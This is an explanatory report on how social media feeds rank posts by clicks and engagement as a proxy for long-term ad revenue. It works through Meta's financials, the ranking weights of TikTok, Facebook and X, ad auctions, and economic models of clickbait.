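# Clicks in place of revenue: how social media feeds came to maximise a proxy

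## The revenue goal, the click objective and the terms used

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. Software selects and orders the posts for each person on each visit. The company behind the feed wants long-term revenue, but nobody can rank this evening's posts by the revenue they will eventually bring in, so engineers have the software maximise something they can measure immediately. The textbook choice is clicks. Researchers in AI safety often cite this as an everyday example of a system that maximises a stand-in for what its designers want.

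Suppose a gossip page posts a link with the headline "You won't guess what this actor does for a living now" and a photo of him with his face blurred. The feed shows the post to 100,000 people, and 8,000 of them click. Its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click, is 8%, while an ordinary post might get 2%. The link leads to a forty-page slideshow that gives the answer only on the last page, and most readers give up by the third. Posts like this are usually called clickbait, because their headline or picture draws more clicks than their content justifies. The ranking software counts the 8,000 clicks as successes and shows the post to another 100,000 people.

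The company has gained nothing from these clicks, because it doesn't charge anyone for clicks on a gossip link. Advertisers paid for the ads between the posts, and people would have scrolled past the same ads if the post had been about something else. If some of the 8,000 decide that the app wastes their time and open it less often, the company will lose money.

### Goal and objectives

A 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguished three descriptions of what an AI system is for. In Analytics India Magazine's summary, the ideal specification is the "wishes" of the people in charge, the design specification is the "blueprint" they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the system's "behaviour".

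This report uses plainer names for feeds. The intended goal is what the designer wants, which here is the company's revenue over years. (Strictly, the company wants profit, but ranking mostly affects revenue.) The specified objective is the quantity that engineers build or train the system to maximise. The realised objective is the quantity that the system's behaviour actually increases, which can be found only by observing what the system does.

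The specified objective has a simple mathematical form. A recommender system, the general name for software that picks items for people, gives each pair of a user u and an item i a number f(u, i). In the standard formulation, which Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, set out, it then shows the item with the highest number:

i*(u) = arg max over i of f(u, i)

The company would like f(u, i) to measure the long-run revenue from showing i to u, but a feed that ranks by clicks uses the probability that u will click on i. That probability is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure or slow to appear. The gossip post can therefore score very high on click probability even if showing it adds nothing to long-run revenue or reduces it. Early recommender systems also used a proxy. They predicted the star rating that a user would give an item,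 and Castells and Jannach describe those ratings as proxies for usefulness. They also point out that f does not have to measure value to the user and can include the provider's profit.

A specification mismatch is a gap between the intended goal and either the specified or the realised objective. With the gossip post, the software correctly predicted that people would click, so the fault lay in the engineers' choice of f rather than in the learning. The realised objective can also differ from the specified one. Heavy users supply a large share of the click records from which the software learns, so a feed meant to raise everyone's clicks may in practice raise those of heavy users and do little for people who visit once a week. The intended goal here is the company's, so a feed that made its users miserable and its owner rich for decades would have no specification mismatch in this sense,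 whatever else was wrong with it.

### How a feed earns money

Nearly all the money comes from advertising. Of the $56.31 billion that Facebook and Instagram's owner took in during the first three months of 2026, ads brought in $55.02 billion, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Ad revenue is a product of four factors:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

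The number of users depends on retention, or whether people keep coming back, which companies often track by counting daily active users. The number of ads shown per unit of time is called the ad load. Advertisers set the price by bidding against each other in an auction.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in September. That is about $17.75 in revenue per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day. A user who spent half an hour a day in the app and saw twenty ads, each sold for just under a cent, would bring in that amount. This breakdown is only an illustration, because Meta's quarterly results include growth rates for ads and prices but not the minutes people spent or the number of ads they saw.

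Those growth rates can be used to check the multiplication. The number of ads shown (ad impressions) is the first three factors multiplied together, so growth in impressions and growth in price should multiply to give growth in revenue. The second-quarter figures come from Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), in which its executives spoke to financial analysts.

| Quarter of 2026 | Ad impressions | Average price per ad | The two multiplied | Reported growth in revenue |
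|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +19% | +12% | +33% | +33% (advertising) |
| Second | +14% | +12% | +28% | +27% (advertising) |
| Third | +10% | +14% | +25% | +26% (all revenue) |

The close match is expected because it is little more than an accounting identity. In the third quarter, Meta had 3% more daily users than a year earlier and showed 10% more ads, so the average user saw roughly 7% more ads. It is less clear whether people spent longer in the apps, the ad load rose, or both.

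Raising one factor can also change the others. Meta said its average price per ad grew more slowly in the first quarter because many of the additional ads appeared in regions and products that earn less per ad, such as Reels, its short-video product. A feed that draws people from more lucrative products to Reels can therefore increase the time they spend while reducing revenue.

A click on an ordinary post is not a factor in this product, so it can affect revenue only by changing one of the factors. Somebody who clicks through to a good article may stay in the app longer tonight or open it again tomorrow. Less obviously, a click can affect the price of ads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on the July call that the company's ad models now use more of what a person does with ordinary posts, as well as with ads, to judge which ads are relevant. A click on a hiking video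 can therefore help to sell boots. The gossip post does little for revenue in any of these ways. It took readers out of the feed and annoyed most of them, and their clicks are mainly evidence of curiosity about blurred faces, which is little help in choosing ads.

We can estimate what the post costs the company by guessing how much it annoys people. Suppose one in a hundred of the first 100,000 people shown it opens the app on one day fewer in the following month. At 19 cents a day, the company loses $190, and the 8,000 clicks brought in no revenue to offset this. The loss is trivial for one post, but a feed that has learned to rank such posts highly will show millions of them.

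Clicks on ads are often confused with clicks on other posts, but they are more directly tied to revenue than a click on a friend's photograph. An advertiser wants people to click on its ad and then buy something, and Zuckerberg said on the same call that businesses using Meta's ad systems pay only when the company gets results for them. Susan Li, the finance chief, reported that better models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases and other actions the advertiser wants) by 15.7%. Both affect the price of an ad fairly directly.

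### Why companies rank by clicks all the same

Clicks arrive within seconds and in huge numbers. Even a mediocre post can get 8,000 in an evening. Each click links one person to one post, so the software can learn which posts to show to whom. Revenue data is slower and sparser, and can't be tied to one person's response to one post. A user who quits an app in March may have been annoyed by a thousand posts since Christmas, and the company's financial records don't connect her departure with any of them.

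Revenue is also noisy, and the gains that engineers look for are small. Li told analysts that Meta had just shipped its largest single improvement to Reels ranking, which raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Exchange rates alone had added about 3% to the company's revenue in the first quarter. An A/B test gives two random groups of users different versions of the feed and compares the results. This removes noise that affects both groups alike, such as exchange rates, but not the noise from differences between users, some of whom are worth far more to advertisers than others.

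A common rule of thumb puts the number of users needed in each group at about 16 × (σ/δ)², where σ is how much the measure varies from person to person (its standard deviation) and δ is the size of the change to be detected. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a new ranking raises revenue per user by 0.15% and clicks by 2%. If revenue per user has a standard deviation of five times its mean, each group needs about 178 million people to detect the change in revenue. If clicks have a standard deviation of twice their mean, 160,000 people per group are enough to detect the change in clicks. The gap is so large because the number of people needed grows with the square of σ/δ, which is high when a measure is noisy and the effect is small. Even the larger test would count only the revenue that came in while it ran.

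Researchers call click records implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a system observes without asking users for their opinion. Castells and Jannach warn that such data can be noisier than explicit ratings and usually contain no negative values, so the entry for a user and an item is either a 1 or missing. A click that the reader regretted is therefore recorded as a 1, the same as a click that she enjoyed.

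Clicks are still a reasonable choice, because people tend to click on what interests them, and people who find interesting things tend to come back. Before anyone tunes a feed for clicks, the click count is therefore probably a decent guide to what is worth showing. Tuning the feed tends to make the count a worse guide, as Goodhart's law describes: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Researchers now distinguish four forms of the law.

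The word "clicks" is now shorthand for engagement, the collective name for the many reactions that large feeds predict for each post, among them clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A typical feed combines these predictions into a ranking score, usually a weighted sum, and orders posts by that score. To show that the new Reels ranking worked, Li cited sessions, reshares and time spent, but not clicks on posts. Like clicks, most engagement reactions, including reshares, are not factors in the revenue product. Time spent is a closer proxy because it is in the product, but it is only one of four factors.

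### The example in alignment writing

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. For years its usual examples were myths and toy problems (the 2018 DeepMind post used King Midas). Feeds were a better example because billions of people already used them. In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for the effective altruism movement, that aligning these systems with their users' values was among the best uses of a computer scientist's time. Later that year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed the click-maximising feed in his book *Human Compatible* and made the much disputed claim that such feeds change their users to make them easier to predict. In 2021 Jonathan Stray, with Vendrov, Nixon and others, connected alignment research with work on recommender systems in *What Are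 You Optimizing For?* They examined how companies had altered real recommender systems to serve values such as well-being, and asked what alignment research could add.

Russell writes that a more predictable user will click more, "thereby generating more revenue". In his account, the company gets what it wants, and users and the public are harmed. This is a serious criticism, but it differs from saying that the company chose the wrong objective for earning revenue. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) similarly describes the usual metric as a proxy that benefits whoever runs the system. It defines the problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole.

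There are three gaps here. The first is between clicks and revenue, and the gossip post is an example of it. The second is between revenue and user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own considered judgement, not what they click. An app that keeps a student up until three in the morning watching ads may earn well from someone who wishes she had gone to bed. The third is between user welfare and the interests of society. People can be quite content with a feed of flattering rumours about their own side, and their neighbours can be worse off for it. This report is mainly about the first gap, which is the least discussed of the three and the only one in which the designer is harmed.

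People often use evidence about one gap as if it applied to another. Carvalho built a small simulated society in which people on a network either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and anyone with a cheating neighbour may ask a recommender for a replacement. The number of replacements represents engagement. A recommender that always proposed cheats produced the most engagement, and one that always proposed cooperators produced the least, because satisfied people stopped asking. This illustrates how discontent can increase engagement, though the result depends a good deal on the rule that only dissatisfied people ask. Recommenders that Carvalho trained to maximise engagement usually, but not always, left the simulated society worse off than those trained for cooperation. The simulation provides no evidence about revenue, since nobody in it pays for anything.

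The gaps are sometimes connected, because harm to users can cost a company money. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health for up to about $18.59 billion. According to Associated Press' *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), the company also agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The maximum payment is about 9% of the $200.97 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for 2025. But it is a legal cost, which falls outside the four factors, and a settlement does not establish how the feeds affected users. Meta's revenue rose by 26% in the quarter in which it booked a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement.

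## How a feed turns a revenue goal into a ranking score

A company gets from a revenue goal to the order of posts on one person's phone in about eight steps. Managers turn the goal into annual targets and divide them among teams. The teams A/B test changes and launch those that improve their metrics. The software learns from records of past behaviour, predicts how a person will react to each available post, combines the predictions into a weighted score, and sorts the posts by that score. Each step leaves something out, usually for a sensible reason, and the final score includes no measure of money.

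### From the yearly plan to a launch decision

Plans need an end date, so a goal of revenue over many years becomes a goal of growth by December. Managers also like measures they can check daily. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X (formerly Twitter), claimed that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs almost every day, though nobody has independently verified the figures, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. A company that set its targets in seconds would no longer be counting what advertisers pay for those seconds, and it would meet its December target even if its feed exhausted people by the following March.

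Dividing the target among teams moves the metrics further from the company's goal. Suppose the feed team is responsible for time spent, the ads team for price per ad, and a growth team for daily users. Managers can then see which teams are doing well, but a feed team that moves people to products with cheaper ads, such as Reels, can meet its target while causing the ads team to miss its own. Each team's metric is a proxy for that team's share of the company's goal, and staff have personal reasons to pursue it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary that draws on conversations with platform designers, describes how ad-funded companies link promotions and bonuses to growth in engagement. An engineer who helps the company by improving retention gets no credit in her performance review if her metric doesn't capture the improvement.

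Teams decide what to launch by running A/B tests, usually short ones, and a single platform may run thousands a year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most teams never keep a holdout (a group of users who don't get the new features) for longer than a quarter, so the tests miss slow effects. Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that if someone quits because six months on an app have done her no lasting good, the company can't tell which of its many changes were responsible unless a test ran for the whole period.

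The tests that decide which changes to launch also optimise the feed. If a team tries a thousand changes and keeps the two hundred that raise time spent, the feed will move towards whatever raises time spent, even if no engineer writes time spent into the ranking code. A feed therefore has two objectives, one in the ranking score and one in the rule for launching changes, and they may differ.

### Candidates, labels and predictions

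When somebody opens a social media app, scoring every available post would take too long, so the software first gathers a manageable number of candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the finished timeline back through the code, reports that X's 2025 code collected about 1,700 candidates for each visit. Some came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from about 35 sources of posts by accounts the user didn't follow. Fixed rules then removed posts that were more than 48 hours old or that the user had already seen.

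X has since changed the design. In the version that X (2026) documented in May, one neural network converts a person's history into a list of numbers, and another converts each post into a similar list. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates for ranking. This method is fast and fairly crude, since it only has to narrow down the posts. But a post that isn't selected never gets a ranking score, even if showing it could have benefited the company.

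A second model makes the predictions. It learns from training labels, which record whether each person shown a post liked it or replied, and how many seconds they watched. Narayanan explains that most of these models, in effect, predict a user's reaction to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. He calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos, leaves records on more than half a million of them.

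Engineers choose these labels largely because they are abundant. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing. But the labels depend on how a post was shown as well as on the post itself. People pay more attention to posts near the top of the feed, so if someone reacts to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, engineers have to work out how much of that was due to position. A post that the old feed never showed has no labels, so each new model learns mostly from posts that the previous model picked.

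The predictions are not very accurate for any one person. According to Narayanan, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the feed recommends, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. But the errors largely cancel out across millions of people, and the models are good at finding posts that will do well with a large audience.

X's model predicts fifteen reactions to each post. They include likes, replies, clicks, dwell (lingering over a post) and four signs of displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model scores each candidate post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others it competes with. X says it does this for consistency and speed. But separate scoring doesn't account for how posts combine, so a ninth dog video gets the same score as it would have if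 it had come first.

Companies are also adding new kinds of input. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of, and language models combine the request with what the feed has inferred from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. This should help the feed predict more accurately whether someone will comment, for example, but it doesn't by itself change whether the company counts a comment as a good result.

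### Weights and the final order

The software now has a dozen or so predictions for each post and combines them into the ranking score, usually by a weighted sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give the version that appeared in a leaked TikTok document:

score = P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E[playtime] × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

P(like) is the predicted probability that the person will like the video, and the other P terms work the same way. E[playtime] is the number of seconds she can be expected to watch, allowing for the chance that she skips it. Each w is a weight. The model learns to predict the probabilities and the seconds, but employees typically choose the weights, relying on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, as Milli and colleagues report. (How they ought to choose them is a research problem in its own right.)

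Here is an example with invented numbers. Post A is a short clip that starts arguments. Post B is a cookery video that half of viewers skip and the other half watch for 40 seconds on average.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(comment) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E[playtime] | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| P(play) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score with weights of 10, 20, 0.02 and 1 | **1.86** | 1.70 |
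| Score with the playtime weight raised to 0.05 | 2.10 | **2.30** |

With the original weights, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.16 + 0.9 = 1.86 and B scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.70, so the argument goes first. If the posts, people and predictions stay the same but the playtime weight rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the cookery video goes first. The order flips when the weight passes about 0.033.

The weights determine how much each action counts relative to the others. Under the first set, one comment counts as much as 1,000 seconds of viewing (20 ÷ 0.02), or nearly seventeen minutes. Under the second, it counts as much as 400 seconds. Someone at the company has to choose the ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the right one.

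The formula doesn't include revenue, and it isn't obvious whether putting the cookery video or the argument first would earn more. If ads appear at regular intervals, the cookery video brings in more tonight because people watch for longer, but those who joined the argument may come back tomorrow to read the replies. A company could in principle set each weight to the average revenue that a reaction causes over the following year, which would make the score a rough estimate of revenue. But it would need to know how much less revenue a person would have brought in if they hadn't reacted, and it has no good way to measure that. Even with those weights, the formula would count everyone's like equally, although advertisers pay far more to reach some people than others.

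A feed that maximised ad revenue would probably differ from one that maximises engagement. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) model such a feed in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*. Their platform sells ads at a fixed price and tries to get as much attention on them as possible, but viewers leave if the feed isn't worth their time, and creators stop making an effort if too few people see their work. The most profitable feed shows some popular creators even to viewers who have no interest in their subject. The extra reach motivates those creators to do better work, which lets the platform show more ads to the viewers who do care about the subject. A weighted sum of one viewer's predicted reactions doesn't account for this effect on creators. The model assumes that the platform knows every viewer's interests and every creator's ability, so it is more useful for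 seeing what a ranking score omits than for designing a feed.

Facebook's engineers seem to have known that their score left things out. In 2010 its formula contained no machine learning. Engineers multiplied a measure of how close the user was to the poster (her "affinity") by a weight for the type of item, and divided by the item's age. In 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", which Narayanan reconstructed from public statements and leaked documents:

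score = affinity × Σ (P(interaction) × weight)

The sum covers likes, comments, reshares and so on. A reshare had 30 times the weight of a like until 2020, when Facebook cut the ratio to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. Narayanan points out that the affinity term should be redundant, since the model can learn whether somebody reacts more to friends than to brands. He suspects that the engineers added it by hand as a stand-in for long-term satisfaction, which the software couldn't measure. On his account, they thought people would be more satisfied if the feed favoured friends' posts, even if this reduced short-term engagement.

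After scoring posts, a feed re-ranks them to correct some of the problems caused by scoring each one separately. X lowers the scores of repeated authors so that one person doesn't fill the screen. In the 2025 code, X also multiplied scores by 0.75 for posts from outside the person's network and by 0.75 again for replies, so a reply from outside the network kept about 56% of its score. These were default values, which X could override. Narayanan adds that a varied feed protects against the model's mistakes, since it is often wrong about what somebody wants at a given moment. Because of re-ranking, the final order isn't quite the order of the original scores, and an outsider who knew every weight still couldn't be certain which post would come first.

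### The weights that Twitter and X published

Most companies keep their weights private, but in March 2023 Twitter published much of its ranking code, along with documentation that listed weights for ten kinds of behaviour. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a like at half the value of a retweet. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures in which a reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 150. The NYU analysis put a reply at 27 retweets, which would be twice as much. On the lower figure, a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. Signs of displeasure also had a large weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because it let people improve their feeds by marking what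 they disliked. The institute also found that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it.

Money did affect the ranking in one way. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy with a subscription, by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who didn't. The multiplier didn't depend on how much ad revenue a post would bring. By 2025 X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input, but outsiders couldn't determine how much it influenced the ranking.

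The 2025 release revealed much less about the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 30, all set to 0.0 because X loaded the real values from elsewhere when the system ran. Outsiders could see which reactions X predicted, and that it classed taking a screenshot as positive, but not how much weight it gave each one. The real values could also differ between users in different experiments, so there may have been no single formula to publish. The audit lists thirteen places where working code depended on something X had held back, including the ranking model.

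In August 2026 X finally released working values. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian security site, that a configuration file added on 13 August made copying a post's link count 40 times as much as a like. He also found bonuses for new authors and penalties for negative reactions. People who copy a link often paste it into a chat, where it may bring another visitor to X, so X may have set the weight high to attract users. That goal would be closer to revenue than likes are, but this explanation is a guess. X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company said spammers could use them to avoid detection, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

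These weights may already be out of date. In October Musk announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that finds posts people are likely to read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. But IBTimes UK found nothing in the announcement showing that X was dropping those signals, and X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. Even a complete release of ranking code would cover only the later steps, since it would include a weight of 40 but not the targets and test results that led somebody to choose it.

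### How ads enter the feed

A separate system chooses the ads. Each time there is a space to fill, the ads compete in an auction, and the usual score has this form:

ad score = bid × P(action) + quality

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. P(action) is the predicted probability that this person will take it. The quality term raises or lowers the total according to how people tend to respond to the ad, for instance how often they hide it.

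Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bootmaker bids $2 per click and the model predicts a 1% chance that this person will click. Multiplying the two gives an expected revenue of 2 cents. A mobile game bids 60 cents and has a 5% chance of a click, which gives 3 cents, so it would win on expected revenue alone. But if people often hide the game's ad and the company subtracts 1.5 cents for this, the game's score falls to 1.5 cents and the boots win. The company has given up about a cent of expected revenue to avoid annoying the person.

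If advertisers paid exactly what they bid, the bid multiplied by the probability would equal the revenue the company could expect from showing the ad once, though many auctions charge the winner somewhat less. The specified objective for ads is therefore much closer to the intended goal than the objective for posts is, at least over the next few minutes. For revenue over the following years, the company depends on the quality term, which is also a proxy.

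The company then has to fit the ads among the posts. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, describe how LinkedIn does this. They break revenue down as follows:

revenue = sessions × ads shown per session × clicks per ad shown × cost per click

LinkedIn controls the second factor by setting a minimum gap between two ads. Its experiments used a normal gap of 6 and tested values from 3 to 9 on groups of about a million members each. Smaller gaps brought in more revenue, but people clicked on a smaller share of the ads and interacted less with the feed. The effects that developed over the following three months were smaller than the immediate ones. The LinkedIn team treats revenue and engagement as two goals that often conflict and uses the gap to trade one off against the other, so engagement can't simply be a measure of revenue.

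X's 2025 code also kept ads apart from the ranking of posts. It scored the posts first, then inserted ads and about twenty other kinds of item at fixed positions. Under this arrangement, two posts with the same predicted reactions get the same score even if people are far more willing to look at an ad after one than after the other. In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary and advertising posts, and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May release included a module for placing ads, which takes account of sensitive content nearby.

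Unlike a click on a post, a click on an ad can be billed to the advertiser. If the bootmaker pays by the click, each one earns the company up to $2. Other advertisers pay for each thousand showings or for each sale, so a click alone may cost them nothing. A team that reports a 3% rise in clicks therefore needs to say which kind it means. Even a rise in billed clicks may not increase revenue. Yan and colleagues warn that advertisers may leave if their ads become less effective, which would lower the cost per click for everyone.

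### Where the mismatch can arise

A feed can miss the company's goal because people chose the wrong objective, or because the trained model behaves unexpectedly even though the objective is reasonable. Suppose the predictions for the argument and the cookery video are exactly right, and the company would earn more in the long run by showing the cookery video first. The original weights put the argument first, so the objective is wrong. More training data won't fix that, so somebody has to change the weights or add a term.

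Now suppose the weights are ideal, but the model overestimates how many people will comment on the argument because the old feed always put such posts at the top, where they got more attention. The feed will again show the wrong post, but this time the objective is good, so the remedy is to correct the predictions.

In a working feed, errors in the weights are hard to tell apart from errors in the predictions. An engineer who sees too many arguments in the feed may cut the weight on comments when the predictions are actually wrong. Her change alters which posts people see, and therefore the labels used to train the next model. The launch rule also makes some errors harder to catch. An error that lowers the team's metric will probably show up in an A/B test and get fixed, while one that raises the metric will pass the test and stay in the feed.

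## Why the most clicked posts and ads are often poor ones

Even a feed that predicted every click perfectly would put many poor posts at the top, because people decide whether to click based on the headline and picture, before they can see the rest. The company's gain or loss, however, depends mostly on what happens after the click.

The gossip post drew 8,000 clicks and cost the company about $190. A plainly titled link to a plum cake recipe draws 3,000 clicks from the same 100,000 showings. If one in twenty of those readers opens the app on one extra day in the following month, the company gains 150 days of use at 19 cents each, or $28.50. A feed that ranks by clicks still puts the gossip first. The loss comes purely from selecting posts on the wrong quantity, since nobody's tastes have changed in this example and no publisher has reacted to the feed.

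Selecting posts by clicks does more damage when the feed shows a smaller share of the available posts. A post can reach the top few dozen out of 1,700 candidates because its content is good or because its headline oversells it, and overselling takes much less work. Posts whose headlines oversell them most are therefore likely to be overrepresented among those people see.

### What clicks miss about retention

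People also click on things they end up liking, so how much the company loses depends on how closely clicks, quality and retention go together. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on safety at technology companies, has a compact model of this. He gives each post three numbers:

- e is its predicted engagement, which here can simply be the chance of a click.
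- q is its quality, a score that doesn't depend on who is looking, such as a rating of how misleading the headline is.
- r is the effect that seeing the post has on whether the user keeps coming back over the long run.

The company cares most about r, which analysts can only infer from experiments. If the three numbers follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), the best estimate of r from the other two is:

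E[r | e, q] = [(ρ_e − γρ_q) / (1 − γ²)] × e + [(ρ_q − γρ_e) / (1 − γ²)] × q

Here ρ_e is the covariance of engagement with retention, ρ_q that of quality with retention, and γ that of engagement with quality. All three variables are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so these covariances are correlations. The subtraction in each numerator separates the effects of engagement and quality so that neither is counted twice. If clickable posts tend to be poor, for example, some of the harm done by poor quality will show up as a weaker correlation between clicks and retention.

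In an invented example, ρ_e and ρ_q are both 0.3 and γ is −0.2. Both weights are then 0.36 ÷ 0.96 = 0.375, so the company should give e and q equal weight when it ranks posts. The table gives the average values of the posts shown if the feed shows a tenth of those available.

| Ranking rule | Average e | Average q | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e alone | 1.75 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
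| e + 0.25q | 1.70 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| e + q | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.83 |

Ranking by clicks alone fills the feed with posts of below-average quality, but it still gives much better retention than a random order. It loses over a third of the gain the company could have had by using both signals, though an engineer who compared it only with a random order would think it a success.

Most of the loss comes from leaving quality out of the ranking, not from a negative correlation between clicks and quality. If the correlation were zero, ranking by both would give an average r of about 0.74, and ranking by clicks alone would still lose 29% of that. In the third row of the table, a small weight on quality recovers nearly half of the loss while average engagement hardly falls. Many posts near the cut-off have similar click rates, so the feed can replace a poor one with a better one and lose few clicks.

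Click ranking does worse than a random order only if ρ_e is negative. This can happen even if, among posts of equal quality, the more clickable ones are better for retention. If b_e and b_q are the formula's weights on engagement and quality, then ρ_e = b_e + γb_q, so when γ is negative, a strong enough effect of quality can outweigh the direct benefit of engagement. For example, if b_e is 0.1, b_q is 0.5 and γ is −0.3, then ρ_e is −0.05 and ranking by clicks drives people away. With equal weights, as in the table, this can't happen at any value of γ. On the large platforms ρ_e seems to be positive, since their users stay longer with ranked feeds than with chronological ones.

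The model assumes a straight-line relationship between clicks and retention, so the most clickable posts are always the best for retention on average. In a feed full of clickbait, they may well be worse for retention than somewhat less clickable posts. A high q also doesn't mean that a post is harmless. Cunningham treats nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship as a separate attribute, which he calls sensitivity. He observes that platforms often lose users when they show less of this content, so it may be good for the company even if it is bad for people.

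### How publishers respond

The posts in that model are fixed, but publishers can see what gets clicks and write their headlines accordingly. In Cunningham's second model, which covers this, honest publishers choose the most clickable true headlines they can find, while dishonest publishers choose the most clickable ones they can think of, true or not. The dishonest publishers have far more headlines to choose from, so false headlines will be overrepresented among the most clickable.

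In the model, poor posts and ads often get the most clicks even though readers learn from experience. Each headline has an appeal, s, which is what the story would be worth to a reader if it were true. A false story is worth nothing to her. She can't tell whether a story is true before clicking, and she clicks if its expected worth is higher than that of whatever else she might be doing at that moment. A higher expected worth therefore means a higher click rate.

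Now imagine that every dishonest publisher writes headlines with an appeal of 10. Readers learn that such headlines are mostly false and click on them less, so a dishonest publisher would do better with an appeal of 8. Publishers keep moving in this way until every level of appeal that they use gets the same click rate. At that point all those headlines must have the same expected worth, which Cunningham calls κ. A headline with appeal s above κ is then true with probability κ/s, since s × κ/s = κ. In terms of numbers of headlines:

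false headlines at s = [(s − κ) / κ] × true headlines at s, for s above κ

Below κ, all headlines are true, because no dishonest publisher would choose one that gets fewer clicks than the alternatives.

As an example, suppose the appeal of true headlines is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and there is one false headline for every four true ones. Then κ is 5. Every headline with an appeal of 5 or less is true, but at 8 only five in eight are true, and at 10 only half are. False headlines make up 20% of the total but a third of those above 5. Headlines above 5 also have the highest click rates, so a feed that ranks by clicks will show mostly those.

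Readers in this model distrust exciting headlines by exactly the right amount. If they distrusted them more, they would miss true stories worth reading. The most clicked headlines are also the best ones to click on, since their expected worth of 5 is higher than that of any headline below them. If the company could remove the false ones, the average worth of a headline above 5 would rise from 5 to 7.5. But clicks can't help the company identify them, because every headline above 5 has the same click rate, whether it is true or false.

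The model assumes a fixed number of dishonest publishers, but in practice a feed that rewards clicks will attract more of them. If false headlines became as common as true ones, κ would fall to about 2.7 and only 27% of headlines with an appeal of 10 would be true. Readers would then click less on all the best stories, and honest publishers with remarkable stories would suffer most.

By contrast, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a feed in which the posts with the most clickbait also tend to be the best made. Creators compete to top a feed that ranks by engagement, which they can raise by adding quality, gaming tricks such as a lurid thumbnail, or both. Tricks take less effort, but users dislike them and won't watch a video that isn't worth their time on balance. A creator who adds more tricks therefore has to add quality to compensate. If tricks took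 more effort, the average quality of what people watch could even fall, because creators would use fewer of them and have less to make up for.

The two models differ on clickbait mainly because they make different assumptions about what people know before they click. In Cunningham's model, readers can't recognise a false story until they have clicked, while in the other, users can judge a video before watching it. The first assumption suits links from unknown pages, such as the gossip post. The second is closer to the case of a subscriber who knows that a YouTuber's videos are good despite their silly thumbnails.

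Immorlica and colleagues looked for their pattern in ratings by 1,730 Twitter users. They used an author's anger as a measure of the trick and a tweet's number of likes as a measure of its quality, and found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 between the two in ranked feeds. This is poor evidence, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more likes.

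In this model, even if posts are well produced, users can be worse off with a feed that ranks by engagement than with one that recommends posts at random. If recommendations are random, creators gain nothing from effort, so people get plain posts without tricks. When the feed ranks by engagement, creators keep adding tricks until the posts are barely worth watching. The company can lose engagement too. For a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement by definition, but Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by quality can get more once creators respond.

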